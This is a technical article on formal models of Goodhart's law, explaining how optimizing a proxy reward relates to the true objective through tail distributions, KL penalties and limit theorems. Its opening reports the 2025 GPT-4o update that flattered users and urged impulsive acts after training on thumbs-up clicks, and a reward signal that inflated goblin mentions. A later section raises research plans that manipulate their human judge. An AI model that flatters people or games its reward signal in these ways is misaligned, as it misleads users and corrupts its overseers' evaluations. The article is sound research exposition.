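# Formal models of when optimizing a proxy stops improving the true objective

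## Goals, proxies and optimization pressure

People often optimize a measurable quantity, called a proxy, because they cannot measure or specify what they want. For example, schools try to raise exam scores when they want students to gain knowledge, and AI developers train chatbots to get good ratings when they want helpful answers. Researchers use formal models to study how long optimizing a proxy keeps improving the true goal, and how further optimization affects that goal.

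In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the trial. The released model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the clicks also tended to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't determine from this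 episode how much weight on the clicks would have been safe.

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant it as a humorous aside, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies how much pressure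 causes the breakdown, or whether the true objective gets worse as a result.

### Notation

Let V be the true objective, U the proxy and X the error, so that U = V + X. Every possible outcome, such as an answer, a research plan or a job applicant, has a value of V, U and X. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the same equation as M = G + ξ.

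A later OpenAI case gives an unusually pure example of X. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that one of OpenAI's reward signals scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above otherwise similar answers that did not. If two answers are equally good and one scores higher because it mentions a goblin, the difference in score is a difference in X. Training then optimized for this signal, and mentions of goblins rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

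The equation by itself assumes nothing, since X is defined as the difference between the proxy and the goal. A model's substantive assumptions are about how large and how extreme X gets, and whether it depends on V. Kwa and Thomas (2023) concede in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that the world may simply contain outcomes with a V and a U, and that X may not correspond to anything natural.

The base distribution is the distribution of outcomes before any optimization, such as the answers of an untuned language model. The average of V under it is the baseline. A proxy can track the true objective closely under this distribution. If X is independent of V and has half its standard deviation, the correlation between U and V is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or about 0.89. But this correlation mostly reflects ordinary outcomes, and it may not hold among the unusual ones that optimization selects.

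### Four courses for the true objective

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process pushes outcomes toward high values of the proxy U. As pressure grows, U rises by construction, and the average of the true objective V can follow one of four courses. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams to illustrate the problem, since students under a strong enough incentive may cheat. The table below extends this example to all four courses. Some of the names in the table come from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

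| Course of V | Exam example | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Higher marks always bring some extra knowledge | "No" or "benign" Goodhart (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |
| Levels off | Extra marks come from exam technique alone | "Weak" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) |
| Peaks and returns to the baseline | Students cheat, stop studying, and know what they knew before the course | "Catastrophic" (Kwa and colleagues) |
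| Falls below the baseline | Cheating also eats the time in which students used to read for themselves | "Strong" (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |

Goodhart's law is called "catastrophic" when the proxy U grows without limit while V ends no higher than the baseline, though this need not be a disaster. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "strong" only when V sinks to its lowest possible value, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" whenever U and V are negatively correlated among the top-scoring outcomes. "Overoptimization" is a broader term for any range of optimization pressure in which the proxy rises while V falls.

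Benign Goodhart shows that a proxy can stop being a good measure and still be worth optimizing, a distinction that Strathern's sentence doesn't make. As the correlation between U and V among the selected outcomes shrinks to zero, the proxy loses nearly all its power to rank the best candidates against one another, but V keeps rising to its maximum.

### Ways of modelling pressure

In the simplest model, optimization means keeping only outcomes whose proxy score U is at least some threshold t, as when a university admits only applicants with at least a certain test score. The question is how the average true value V of the remaining outcomes changes as t rises.

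Best-of-n draws n samples from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization pressure. For example, a chatbot might draft 16 answers and show the user the one rated highest by a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score outputs.

A third approach maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point. For example, developers fine-tuning a chatbot on reward-model scores may deduct points as its answers drift from those of the untuned model. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions or producing text. The developers look for the policy with the highest value of the average proxy score U minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. A smaller β means more optimization pressure. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

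In other models, the optimizer raises the proxy in small steps. A warehouse robot, for example, might alter its route slightly after each trial, always in the direction that raises its score fastest. Optimization pressure in these models is how far the policy moves before someone stops the process, and nothing keeps the policy near its starting point.

A result about one kind of optimization pressure may not hold for another. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* relies on the threshold model, and Kwa and Thomas warn there that real training has biases that selection by threshold lacks. They also point to experiments in which reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same level of optimization.

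### KL divergence

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time before training and 90% of the time after, and otherwise answers "no". The divergence of the trained model from the untuned one is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. The divergence would be zero if training had changed nothing, and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if the trained model always answered "yes".

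The measure also allows a threshold to be compared with a penalty. Keeping only the top 1% of outcomes gives ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and keeping only the top one in a million gives about 13.8 nats.

KL divergence can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more common. A trained model might behave exactly like the untuned one 99% of the time and otherwise produce one particular text that the untuned model would write once in a million tries. That text is then about 10,000 times as common, but the divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than a quarter of the figure for the yes-or-no example. Whether this matters depends on how high the proxy score of such a rare text can be, and therefore on the tail of the score's distribution.

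### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. To compare distributions fairly, the table uses multiples of each distribution's median, the size that half of all draws exceed, and ignores the sign of the normal draws. It gives the chance that a draw exceeds ten times the median, and then the chance that a draw above that level also exceeds twenty times the median.

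| Distribution | Beyond 10 times typical | Beyond 20 times, given beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 65 billion | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Exponential | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Power law (tail proportional to 1/x²) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4 |

The right-hand column matters more. As a threshold rises in equal steps, the probability of exceeding it falls by a growing factor under a normal distribution, a constant factor under an exponential distribution, and a shrinking factor under a power law.

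Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by eᵗˣ, grows without limit as x grows. This means extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. In a light-tailed distribution, they become rare at least as fast as under some exponential distribution. Exponential distributions are themselves light-tailed, but they are a borderline case that some theorems exclude.

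Strictly, no real reward model can have heavy-tailed scores, because it accepts texts only up to a maximum length and there are finitely many such texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as heavy-tailed in effect if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well.

The distinction matters for proxies because U is the sum of the goal and an error. When two independent terms are heavy-tailed, a very large sum is usually large because one term is extreme, and that term may be the error. The limit theorems for an error independent of the goal depend on this property.

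### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms by which optimization breaks the link between proxy and goal, and formal models cover some of these more thoroughly than others.

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Limit theorems with an independent error make this precise, as do proofs about best-of-n.
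- Extremal: pressure moves outcomes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Theorems in which the error depends on V capture this.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that cuts the link, as when a teacher alters the recorded grades. The nearest models are the proofs about attributes that the proxy leaves out, since there the optimizer changes the world instead of choosing among given outcomes.
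- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Formal work on tails mostly lacks this second agent, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave it to future research.

The mechanism behind a Goodhart effect does not determine how V changes as optimization pressure increases. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship, which does not necessarily reduce V. In their simplest regressional model, with normal noise, outcomes selected for a high proxy still have a higher V than outcomes in general. They regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure, but how much V is lost to it depends on the noise.

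### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof establishes how V behaves in every case that meets its assumptions, including at optimization pressures no experiment could reach, but it doesn't show that real rewards meet those assumptions. Kwa and colleagues prove that V grows without limit when the error is light-tailed and independent of V, but they acknowledge that real errors seem to violate independence. Many proofs also cover only the limit of infinite pressure, so they give little help in deciding when to stop optimizing.

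Simulations can help in deciding when to stop optimizing a proxy, because researchers specify the true objective, V, in advance and can plot it at every level of optimization pressure. Researchers can also count how often V falls, though the count depends on which environments and rewards they include.

In a controlled experiment, researchers vary the optimization pressure and hold everything else fixed, so they can attribute a change in behavior to the pressure. OpenAI's 2025 update did not isolate the pressure in this way. Nobody can write down the true objective V for a real language model, so researchers commonly use a "gold standard" reward in its place and treat it as the truth. The experiment will then miss any flaw that the gold standard shares with the proxy.

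Researchers can test a proof's assumptions by measuring existing rewards. Kwa and colleagues, for example, sampled texts and examined the tail of the scores that two open reward models gave them. They could observe only the tail of U, while their theorems concern the tail of X. They take a light-tailed U as strong but not conclusive evidence that X is light-tailed, because in unusual cases U can be light-tailed when V and X are both heavy-tailed. Sampling is also an inefficient way to reach the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for texts with very high scores.

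## Limit theorems when the error is independent of the goal

In the example of a university that admits applicants by test score U, let V be an applicant's knowledge and X their luck on the day of the test, such as which questions came up. If X is independent of V, knowing how much an applicant has learned doesn't help you predict their luck. Several theorems describe what happens to the average knowledge of the admitted applicants, E[V | U ≥ t], as the university raises its threshold t without limit.

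### Normal goal, normal error

Let V and X be independent and normal, with mean zero and variances a and b. Among outcomes that score exactly u, the average of V is

E[V | U = u] = a/(a + b) · u.

V therefore rises on average by the same share, a/(a + b), of any increase in U, however high U already is. When U is above a threshold, the average of V is this same share of the average of U, and it grows without limit as the threshold rises. This holds even if the error has the larger variance, although the share is then below one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive a similar formula for normal variables that may be correlated.

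For example, if X has half the standard deviation of V, the share is 0.8. Among the top 1% of outcomes by proxy score, V averages 2.38 standard deviations above its mean, and among the top one in a million it averages 4.43. Selecting on V directly would give 2.67 and 4.95. Selecting on the proxy achieves 89% of the possible gain at both thresholds, which matches the correlation of 0.89 between U and V under the base distribution.

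The correlation among the selected outcomes does shrink, to 0.53 in the top 1% and 0.35 in the top one in a million. These outcomes have similar values of U, but they still differ in how they divide U between V and X. Theorem 2 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang gives the rate of decline. Let ε be the standard deviation of X divided by that of V, and let α be the share of outcomes kept. As α goes to 0, the correlation within the top share α approaches

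1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

This falls very slowly. They estimate that the proxy remains informative about the selected outcomes while α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). If the correlation under the base distribution is 0.99, that bound is about one in 50 billion.

### The error's hazard rate

A more general argument covers errors that are not normal. An outcome with V = v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v. Selection therefore multiplies the original density of V, f(v), by the chance of such an error:

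density of V given U ≥ t ∝ f(v) · P(X ≥ t − v).

Outcomes with a higher v need less luck, so they get more weight. How much more depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The hazard rate h(x) measures this: it is the density of X at x divided by P(X ≥ x). If X were a lifespan, h(x) would be the death rate at age x. Dividing all the weights by P(X ≥ t), which is the same for every v, gives

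P(X ≥ t − v) / P(X ≥ t) = exp(∫ h(s) ds, from s = t − v to t) ≈ exp(h(t) · v).

The approximation works when V is bounded and h changes little over an interval as wide as the range of V. The threshold then affects V only through h(t), and there are three main cases:

- If h(t) grows without limit, the weight concentrates on the highest values of v, and V approaches its maximum. A normal error with variance b has a hazard rate of about x/b for large x. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* illustrates the effect with a normal draw that is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean: the chance that it also exceeds 5 is below 1%.
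- If h(t) is constant, the weights stop changing, and V levels off.
- If h(t) tends to 0, all values of v end up with equal weight, and V returns to the baseline. An error with a power-law tail proportional to 1/xᵏ has a hazard rate of k/x.

When h(t) is small, the average of V exceeds the baseline by about h(t) times the variance of V. If V is unbounded, the weight exp(h(t) · v) can grow faster than f(v) shrinks, so the tail of V matters too.

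### Exponential errors and the plateau

Theorem 1 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang covers a goal that is uniform on [0, 1] and an exponential error of rate λ. The chance that X exceeds t − v is then exp(−λt) · exp(λv). The factor containing t is the same for every v, so it cancels. Once t reaches 1, the average of V stays at

1/(1 − exp(−λ)) − 1/λ.

With λ = 4, V plateaus at about 0.77, compared with a baseline of 0.5. It reaches this level when the top 25% of outcomes remain, and stricter selection neither raises nor lowers it. For large λ the plateau is about 1 − 1/λ, so V falls short of its maximum by about one standard deviation of the error.

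The correlation between U and V is exactly zero on the plateau because an exponential variable is memoryless. However much luck an applicant needed to pass, the expected surplus beyond that amount is 1/λ, so strong and weak applicants who pass have the same average score.

The mean of V can also plateau when V has no upper limit. Let V be exponential with rate 2, so its baseline mean is 0.5, and let X be exponential with rate 1. Selection multiplies the density of V, which is proportional to exp(−2v), by exp(v). The resulting density is proportional to exp(−v), so the mean of V levels off at 1.

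If V has rate 1 and the error X has rate 2 instead, X levels off at 1 and V grows without limit. If both have rate 1, V averages about t/2. With a constant hazard rate, V therefore plateaus only if its tail falls off faster than the error's.

### Power-law errors and the return to the baseline

Let V be uniform on [0, 1] again, and let the density of X be proportional to 1/x^β above some minimum η. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that β is greater than 3, so that the error has a finite variance. The hazard rate of X is (β − 1)/x, which tends to 0. For large t, the average of V is therefore about 0.5 + (β − 1)/(12t), which falls toward the baseline of 0.5 as t grows.

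The table compares a power-law error with β = 3.5 to normal and exponential errors. All three have the same standard deviation, so the correlation between U and V is 0.9 under each base distribution. The exponential and power-law columns come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas, and the normal column comes from direct integration.

| Outcomes kept | Average V, normal error | Average V, exponential error | Average V, power-law error |
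|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top one in a million | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

In tests that stop at the top 10%, the proxy with power-law error does slightly better than the other two. Neither its correlation with the goal nor its results under moderate selection show that it will fail under stronger selection.

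Two of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems describe the correlation in the power-law case. Their Theorem 3 shows that for very small α the correlation within the top share α is negative. Writing s for the standard deviation of the error, it is approximately

−α^(1/(β−1)) / (√12 · (β − 2) · s).

This goes to 0 as selection becomes stricter, so the correlation must turn negative and then move back toward 0. Theorem 4 covers the threshold t = 1 + η, which even an outcome with V = 1 reaches only if its error is at least η. As the error shrinks, the share of outcomes above this threshold shrinks in proportion to s. The correlation among them tends to −√((β − 3)/(2(β − 2))) if β is between 3 and 4, and to −1/(β − 2) if β is above 4. This limit is most negative near β = 4, at about −1/2.

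The correlation is negative because power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a lot. Given that X is at least x, its average is x + x/(β − 2), so the average excess over x grows with x. An applicant who knows little needs a lot of luck to pass, and those who get it tend to get far more than they needed. The highest scores among the admitted applicants therefore go disproportionately to the weaker ones.

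### Why V cannot fall below the baseline

An independent error can make selection useless, but it can't make the average of V worse than no selection at all. The proof takes two lines. For every value x of the error,

E[V | X = x, U ≥ t] = E[V | V ≥ t − x] ≥ E[V],

because X carries no information about V, and removing the lowest values of V cannot lower its average. Averaging over x gives E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V] for every t.

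*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this as an exercise, and its technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, contains the answer.

The proof compares selection at t only with no selection, not with selection at a lower threshold, so the average of V can still fall from a peak as t rises. Raising the threshold slightly removes the outcomes that score just above t, and the average falls if those outcomes have a higher average V than the ones that remain. In the power-law example, many outcomes that score around 1 combine a high V with a small error. An outcome that scores 20 must have an error of at least 19, and its V could be almost anything between 0 and 1. Raising the threshold from around 1 to around 20 therefore lowers the average of V.

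A commenter on the original post objected to calling a mere return to the starting point "catastrophic". Kwa and Thomas had meant the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns a new task loses an old skill and performs about as badly as chance. How bad the baseline is depends on the application. For a developer trying to make a language model safe, returning to the baseline means that the tuned model is no better aligned than the untuned one. The reply to the comment adds that if a very capable system greatly affects the world, even a random choice among its possible plans could be a global catastrophe.

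### Two general theorems

Kwa and colleagues replace particular distributions with conditions on the tails. Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which V returns to the baseline. Let V and X be independent, and suppose that:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential: if X₁ and X₂ are independent copies of X, then P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- For some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

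Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V].

The second condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large by itself. The factor of 2 appears because either error could be the large one. Power laws satisfy the condition, as do log-normal distributions and tails like exp(−xᶜ) with c between 0 and 1. The third condition requires the tail of V to be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t.

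The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions, using a cutoff c(t) that grows without limit, but so slowly that P(X > t − c(t)) and P(X > t) become nearly equal. In the paper's illustration, t = 25 and c(t) = 4.

| Value of V | Effect on the average of V |
|---|---|
| Below −c(t) | Vanishes, because V rarely takes such low values and selection makes them rarer |
| Between −c(t) and c(t) | Leaves the average at the baseline, because all these values get nearly equal weight |
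| Between c(t) and t − c(t) | Vanishes, because V and X would both have to be fairly large, which is rare for a subexponential error |
| Above t − c(t) | Vanishes, because a very large V is much rarer than a very large X |

The second row is the hazard-rate argument for an error whose tail becomes flat. The last row shows why the tails must differ by more than a factor of t. Outcomes in that row's region have a V of about t, so they add roughly t · P(V > t) / P(X > t) to the average. Even a vanishing share of the selected outcomes can raise the average if their V is large enough.

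A heavy tail alone does not guarantee that the average of V converges. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example where V is standard normal and X equals 2ⁿ with probability 2/3ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When t is just above a power of two, an outcome with that error passes only if V makes up the small difference, which raises the average of V to about 0.44. As t increases further, the average falls back toward 0, because passing then usually requires an error of at least the next power of two. This repeats at every power of two, so the average has no limit. The subexponential condition excludes such uneven tails.

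Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. Let V and X be independent, and suppose that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, then E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit.

To prove this, Kwa and colleagues compare outcomes with V below any level c to outcomes with V above c + 1. The former can pass only if X exceeds t − c, while the latter pass whenever X exceeds t − c − 1. Under the tail condition, the probability that X exceeds t − c becomes negligible relative to the probability that it exceeds t − c − 1 as t grows. Nearly all the selected outcomes therefore have V of at least c, and since c could be any number, the average of V grows without limit. The proof works however light the tail of V is, as long as V has no upper bound.

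Neither theorem covers exponential errors, because P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) is always exp(−λ), so it approaches neither 0 nor 1 as t grows. The result can be a plateau, as in the example with rates 2 and 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi, summarizing earlier work, list a light-tailed goal with a light-tailed error as "benign", meaning that V reaches its maximum. This is true for normal variables but not for this exponential pair.

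### When the goal is heavy-tailed too

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if V and X both have tails like exp(−xᶜ), the most likely way to reach a high score changes at c = 1. Suppose V + X must be 10. With c = 2, an even split has a density proportional to exp(−(5² + 5²)) = exp(−50), while getting the whole 10 from one term has a density proportional to exp(−100), so the even split is far more likely. With c = 1/2, the even split gives about exp(−4.5) and the one-sided outcome about exp(−3.2), so the one-sided outcome is more likely.

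The post works through the case c = 1/2. If V and X have the same distribution, a very high score comes almost entirely from V half the time and almost entirely from X the other half, so the average of V grows like t/2. If V is scaled down by half, its tail becomes lighter than that of X by a factor that grows faster than any power of t, and the average of V returns to the baseline. If V has the larger scale instead, the average of the error X returns to its own baseline, and selecting on the proxy works almost as well as selecting on the goal.

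Power laws have a more gradual transition. In Theorem 5 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the density of V is proportional to 1/v^γ and that of X to 1/x^β, with both exponents above 3. A larger exponent means a lighter tail. Their calculations give three cases:

| Exponents | Correlation among the top outcomes | Average of V |
|---|---|---|
| γ below β | Tends to 1 | Grows in proportion to t |
| γ between β and β + 1 | Positive, tends to 0 | Grows like t^(1 − (γ − β)) |
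| γ above β + 1 | Negative, tends to 0 | Returns to the baseline |

The published theorem differs from the middle row in giving a negative correlation whenever γ exceeds β. This result depends on a certain constant being positive, but the proof establishes that only when γ exceeds β + 1. When γ is between β and β + 1, the constant is negative, so the correlation is positive, and the paper's formula for the average of V grows without limit. For example, if β = 3.5 and γ = 4, the average of V grows like the square root of t even though the error has the heavier tail.

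The corrected boundary agrees with the general theorem of Kwa and colleagues. The ratio of the two tails is proportional to 1/t^(γ − β), so their requirement that p exceed 1 means that γ > β + 1. When γ is between β and β + 1, high scores come mostly from large errors, but rare outcomes with an enormous V keep raising the average V. Similarly, a venture capital fund can do well even if most of the companies it scores highly fail, as long as a few succeed on a large enough scale.

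### A rule of thumb for selectivity

The limits above don't tell a decision-maker where to stop. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule based on ρ, the correlation between the proxy and the goal under the base distribution: do not keep a smaller share of outcomes than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1).

When the error is independent, this is the ratio ε of the two standard deviations. A correlation of 0.9 would allow a university to admit about the top 49% of applicants, and a correlation of 0.99 about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

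The rule comes from Theorem 4, which assumes a uniform goal and a very small power-law error. In that setting, the correlation among the selected outcomes turns negative when α is of the same order as ε, which determines how the safe share scales with the error but not its exact size. For β = 3.5, the paper's formulas put the peak of V near the top 10% when ρ is 0.9 and near the top 3% when ρ is 0.99. A university that followed the rule with ρ = 0.9 would stop at an average V of about 0.75, when it could have reached 0.90.

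With other distributions, the stopping point can be much further out or not exist. With a normal error, stricter selection always raises V, so there is no stopping point. In the paper's example with two power laws (β = 3.5, γ = 7 and a ratio ε of 1/256), the harmful effect appears only around the top one in 4 million, whereas the rule would stop at one in 256. The rule is therefore a warning about what a high correlation can hide, but a poor guide to how selective to be. Applying it also requires an estimate of ρ, which is hard to get when nobody can measure V.

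El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider combining several proxies whose errors are independent of one another. Averaging four equally accurate proxies halves the standard deviation of the error and would raise the correlation with the goal from 0.9 to about 0.97. But the average's error has a tail as heavy as that of the heaviest-tailed individual error, so under enough optimization pressure V still returns to the baseline. They suggest robust statistics as a remedy. The median is a simple example, because the median of three scores is far too high only if at least two of the errors are. If each error exceeds some high level once in 1,000 cases, the median error does so about three times in a million.

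### Rating research plans

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies the model to a proposal for using AI systems to produce safety research. In a simplified version, a developer draws random documents of 10,000 bits and keeps only those that a human judge rates very highly. V is the quality of the plan in the document and X is the judge's rating error. If V is light-tailed, strong selection beats a random choice in the limit only if the judge's errors are also light-tailed. If V is heavy-tailed, selection still helps as long as the tail of the errors is not much heavier than V's. Since nobody knows which kind of tail V has, Kwa and Thomas conclude that the safe course is to find a judge whose errors are light-tailed.

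They do not expect independence to hold for such plans. More complicated plans are likely to have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to judge, so V and X would both vary more among them. A formal mathematical proof, by contrast, can be both excellent and easy to check. One reader's review of the post raises the more serious problem that a plan might contain manipulation clever enough to fool the judge. Errors of that kind would not behave like independent noise.

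## Limit theorems when the error depends on the goal

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who pointed out that a research plan might manipulate its judge, also has a broader objection. In a review printed under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, she argues that it is implausible for the error X to be independent of the true objective V. People choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in familiar circumstances, and it fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar ones. Smiles on human-looking faces are normally a sign of happy people, but they would be almost no evidence of happiness in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people. Unlike random noise, such an error is small in the circumstances where people chose the proxy and large elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as the extremal mechanism.

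The post's authors conceded much of this in the comments. They called independence "absolutely a strong assumption", and one wrote that extremal Goodhart was more important overall, though it was not what they were trying to model. They had not studied cases where V falls without limit, because independence rules those out and they could not think of a simple assumption to replace it. They expected similar results to hold even if independence were relaxed a good deal. For example, it might be enough for the error to be light-tailed at every value of V.

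Independence between the error X and the goal V is a stronger assumption than it seems, because X is defined as the proxy U minus V. If applicants are scored by a lottery number unrelated to their knowledge, the error is that number minus their knowledge, so it is lower on average for more knowledgeable applicants. For X to be independent of V, an extra unit of V must raise U by one unit on average, even among the most extreme outcomes.

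### Which outcomes pass the threshold

When X depends on V, the formula for how selection reweights V needs the chance of a large enough error at each particular value of V:

density of V given U ≥ t ∝ f(v) · P(X ≥ t − v | V = v).

The second factor is the chance that an outcome with V = v passes. If the error is independent of V, this chance never falls as v rises. Whenever that holds, better outcomes get at least as much weight as worse ones, so selection cannot bring the average of V below the baseline.

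But if worse outcomes have larger errors, they may be more likely to pass. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that V then tends toward the values where the error's tail is thickest.

### Errors confined to a band

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light-tailed errors are not enough. V is standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4; otherwise it is zero. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every value of V and exact for all the best outcomes.

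An outcome can score at least 10 either by having a V of at least 10, which happens about once in 10²³ draws, or by lying in the noisy band with a very large error, which happens about once in 2.3 million draws. Nearly all selected outcomes therefore come from the band, so their average V cannot end up above 1.

Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, not 0 as the paper states. Selection favors the top of the band because an outcome with V = 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than one with V = −1. At a threshold of 10, the outcome with V = 1 is about 180 times as likely to pass, and this ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises. The example still shows its main result, that V stays bounded. If the same noise applied at every value of V, the average of V would grow without limit.

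Moving the band down to values of V between −2 and −1 lowers the limit to −1, which is again the top of the band. This is below the baseline of 0, so strong selection can be worse than no selection even when errors are unbiased and light-tailed. The table shows the average of V above each threshold, computed by numerical integration.

| Threshold t | Noise at every V | Noise for V from −1 to 1 | Noise for V from −2 to −1 |
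|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 | −0.97 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 | −1.22 |
| Limit | No upper limit | 1 | −1 |

The proxy in the last column has the highest correlation with V under the base distribution, at 0.80, compared with 0.52 for the middle proxy and 0.45 for the one with noise everywhere. It also does best at a threshold of 2, which about 3% of outcomes reach. But at a threshold of 4, which one outcome in 1,800 reaches, V averages almost one standard deviation below the baseline.

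A university could face this problem if its test were exact for most applicants but a careless examiner marked one group of weak applicants. Scores too high for any student to earn on merit would come almost entirely from that group.

A comment under the 2023 post argues that when light-tailed, independent errors give good results, they do so partly "for the wrong reason", because excellent outcomes get overestimated as much as mediocre ones. In the original example, switching from a proxy with noise at every V to the banded proxy only removes errors, mostly from very good and very bad outcomes, yet V becomes bounded instead of growing without limit.

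Dependence does not always lower V. If the noisy band ran from 2 to 3, the limit would be 3. The limit depends on which values of V have large errors, and a test of the error's tail that ignores V cannot detect this.

### Unbiased errors that send V to minus infinity

In the banded examples, V cannot end up below the bottom of the band. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* removes this lower bound by letting the errors grow as V gets worse. In a simple version of its construction, V is standard normal and the proxy is exact whenever V is positive. When V is negative, the error is V² or −V² with equal probability, so the proxy is still unbiased at every value of V.

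An outcome scores at least 100 only if V is at least 100, or if V is below about −10.5 and the coin flip is lucky. The second case is vastly more likely, so among outcomes that score above a high threshold t, V averages about −√t.

The variance of the error in this example also grows without limit as V falls. The post therefore asks, as an exercise, for an example in which the variance stays bounded. Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang provides one. V is never positive, and −V is exponential with rate 1, so V has a baseline of −1 and a variance of 1. At every value v, the error has mean zero and the same variance ε². It equals a fixed negative number half the time, and otherwise it comes from a power law whose density is proportional to 1/x^β, with

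β = 4 + 1/(1 − v).

The exponent is 5 when v = 0 and approaches 4 as v falls, so worse outcomes have slightly heavier tails. Measuring t in units of the error's scale, the chance of passing a high threshold is roughly proportional to t^(−3 − 1/(1 − v)). Multiplying by the density of V, which is eᵛ, and dropping the factor t⁻³, which is the same for all outcomes, gives each v a weight of about

exp(v − ln t/(1 − v)).

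The first term penalizes very negative values of v because they are rare. The second penalizes values near zero because their errors have lighter tails, and this penalty grows with t. The weight is greatest at v = 1 − √(ln t), which goes to minus infinity as t rises.

A high correlation does not prevent this. With ε = 0.1, the correlation between U and V under the base distribution is 0.995, and the error has the same small variance for good and bad outcomes. But the far tail determines the limit, and the variance only weakly constrains that tail.

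The decline is extremely slow, though. For V to average −10, the threshold would have to be roughly 10⁴⁶ times the scale of the error, and fewer than one outcome in 10¹⁴⁰ would pass. The theorem shows that the mean and variance of the error alone are not enough for any guarantee, but this construction poses no practical danger. The band from −2 to −1, however, does harm at optimization pressures that people could apply.

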